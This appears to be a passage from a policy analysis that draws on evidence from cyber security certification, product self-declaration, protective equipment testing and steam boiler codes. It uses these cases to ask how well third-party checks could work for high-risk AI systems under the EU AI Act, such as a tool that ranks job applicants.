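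The official evaluation surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not try to count attacks, because they are infrequent and organisations may hide them. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them. The second group was about as confident in its own security, which the evaluators took as a sign of overconfidence. Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have introduced the controls anyway. Only 16% had sought the certificate mainly to improve their security, and 35% did so because a contract required it.

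Clark also said that organisations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation published the same day, 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

Incidents can also lead organisations to improve their controls. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which questions the same organisations repeatedly, found that those that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to improve their use of all five controls afterwards. A simple count could therefore make the controls look useless, because it would include organisations that adopted them after an incident. In the latest round, 82% of medium-sized and large businesses reported some kind of incident.

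The scheme probably reduces common attacks, though nobody knows by how much. The main reason to think so is that the technical study shows how it would. Certification has not made organisations immune. *Mind the security gap* notes high-profile attacks on organisations that held the certificate at the time. Uptake has also been low. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. The AI Act avoids the problem of low uptake by making its requirements compulsory.

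### Goods that makers certify themselves

Makers of many household electrical products may declare that their own goods are safe, as most providers of Annex III systems will. Testing companies have long argued that self-declaration does not work. In 2022 their association, TIC Council, surveyed self-declared electrical goods on the EU market to find out whether they met the legal safety requirements (Nemko, *Product Compliance in Europe*, 2023). Intertek (2023) concluded from the survey that the market was still full of non-compliant self-declared products and that their number seemed to be rising.

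Nemko, Intertek and the members of TIC Council sell product tests. Their financial interest makes the choice of products important, though it does not make the findings false. A laboratory that buys the cheapest chargers from unknown online sellers will find many failures, and would probably also find many among chargers with forged test certificates. A high failure rate among self-declared goods is weak evidence about outside testing unless someone has bought comparable tested goods in the same way.

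*Combatting Substandard PPE* (2026), from the British safety equipment trade association BSIF, reports that 96% of the helmets, gloves and other protective products from suppliers on the association's register passed, while 82% of those from other suppliers failed. The association has an interest in making its register look valuable. Its figures also don't isolate the effect of outside testing, because the law already requires an outside body to approve much of this equipment. Some of the products therefore failed because sellers ignored the rules, which a stricter rule alone would not fix.

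Of the products, 43% failed the performance tests, and another 39% performed adequately but had faulty documents or markings. Authorities should report these two kinds of failure separately for high-risk AI. A single failure rate would combine ranking tools that lack a declaration with ones that reject deaf applicants, and would hide which problem was more common.

No independent study seems to have compared randomly purchased self-declared and outside-tested versions of the same product using the same tests. Without such a study, the claim that outside testing makes consumer goods safer rests mainly on assurances from those who sell the testing. The claim that self-declaration is good enough has no better support.

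### Steam boilers

Engineers often cite steam boilers as the great success of technical standards. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in the US in 1880, the year the society was founded, when consistent inspection hardly existed. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), by a pipe contractor, counts more than 2,000 between 1880 and 1890 and describes operators who regularly turned up the pressure. In March 1905 an explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Another, at a tin plate works in Canton, Ohio, killed at least 15 people in 1910, according to Farm Collector. States began to pass boiler laws, and about ten years after Brockton the society published its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. ASME describes the code as rules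 for design, fabrication and inspection, which volunteer experts write and revise.

Boilers suit certification because engineers can calculate when they will burst. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the wall. A boiler with a radius of 750 mm and a wall 12 mm thick, at a pressure of 1 megapascal (about ten times atmospheric pressure), has a wall stress of 62.5 megapascals. If the rules allow up to 80 megapascals, it passes. Once rust has thinned the wall to 9 mm, the stress rises to 83 megapascals and the boiler fails. An inspector can detect this by measuring the wall's thickness with a gauge, before anyone is hurt.

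The US no longer has boiler explosions on the scale of the 1880s, but it is hard to say how much the boiler code contributed, because no state served as a control group and other changes happened in the same decades. Factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, manufacturers got better steel and learned to weld it, and insurers inspected the boilers they covered.

Modern statistics are not comparable with the figure of 159 boiler explosions in 1880. The National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, recorded 2,612 incidents in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996, but it included failures far less serious than an explosion. The higher totals therefore do not show that boilers became more dangerous.

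Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports 2,686 accidents in 2000, most of them caused by operator error or poor maintenance. Faulty design or manufacture caused only one death that year. Most of the remaining danger came from how people ran the boilers, and no check before sale could have prevented that.

Regular inspection catches some dangerous equipment. Missouri issues more than 20,000 inspection certificates a year and typically finds about 2,000 boilers and pressure vessels in dangerous condition, according to Insurance Journal (2017). This is strong evidence that equipment can pass when new and become unsafe later. The city of St. Louis was exempt from the state's rules. In April 2017, a vessel the size of a van exploded at a box factory there and landed in a neighbouring business. Afterwards, in Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City’s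 Boiler Standards After Blast* (2017), the head of the National Board argued that an engineer who works for the owner cannot inspect objectively, since the boss may want to finish a production run first. However, he represents inspectors, and one explosion cannot show whether accidents are more common in exempt cities.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) issued its recommendation to St. Louis in July 2022. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2026) records that the city passed new rules on inspections and inspectors' qualifications in autumn 2025, more than eight years after the explosion.

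### What the more successful schemes have in common

Boiler rules and Cyber Essentials have the most convincing explanations of how they reduce harm, though the size of the effect is uncertain in both. They share four features, and the table shows how the AI tool that ranks job applicants compares on each.

| Feature | Steam boilers | Cyber Essentials | Ranking tool under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
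| Known failure mechanism | Pressure exceeds what the wall can bear | Attackers exploit known flaws and weak settings | In part: engineers know some causes of bias but cannot list them all |
| Measurable threshold | Maximum pressure and minimum thickness | Mostly yes-or-no controls | Error rates are measurable, but the provider sets the limit |
| Inspection in use | Periodic, usually by an outsider | Yearly renewal, with outside tests at the Plus level | The provider's own monitoring, with no fixed schedule of outside checks |
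| Feedback into the standard | Committees revise the code; accident investigators recommend changes | Yearly review of the controls | Incident reports go to authorities; most of the standards are unfinished |

This list of features is plausible but not proven, because it comes from two schemes that seem to have worked. Medical device certification and Common Criteria have these features only in part, and their records are more mixed, which is consistent with the list but doesn't confirm it.

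High-risk AI systems vary in how closely they resemble boilers. A system that closes lift doors is much like a boiler, because engineers can measure its main danger and building owners already have their lifts inspected. A tool for spotting tumours has a partial threshold, because a hospital can compare it with radiologists, and later diagnoses will reveal some of its errors. Ranking tools, exam-marking systems and credit scores are least like boilers.

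Governments can choose to set common limits and require random inspections, but understanding how an AI system fails is harder. Boiler inspectors know that a thin wall is dangerous even if the boiler has never leaked. Assessors usually cannot look inside a large language model and see that it will mark down an applicant for a career gap, so they have to discover this by testing its behaviour on one kind of applicant at a time.

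Feedback may be hardest to get for tools that make decisions about people. Everyone in Brockton knew that the boiler had exploded. Janovsky and colleagues could study certified software only because researchers had spent years reporting flaws, by product and version, to a public database. Applicants who never learn of an unfair ranking cannot report it, so the committee that revises the standard may know of few failures to learn from.
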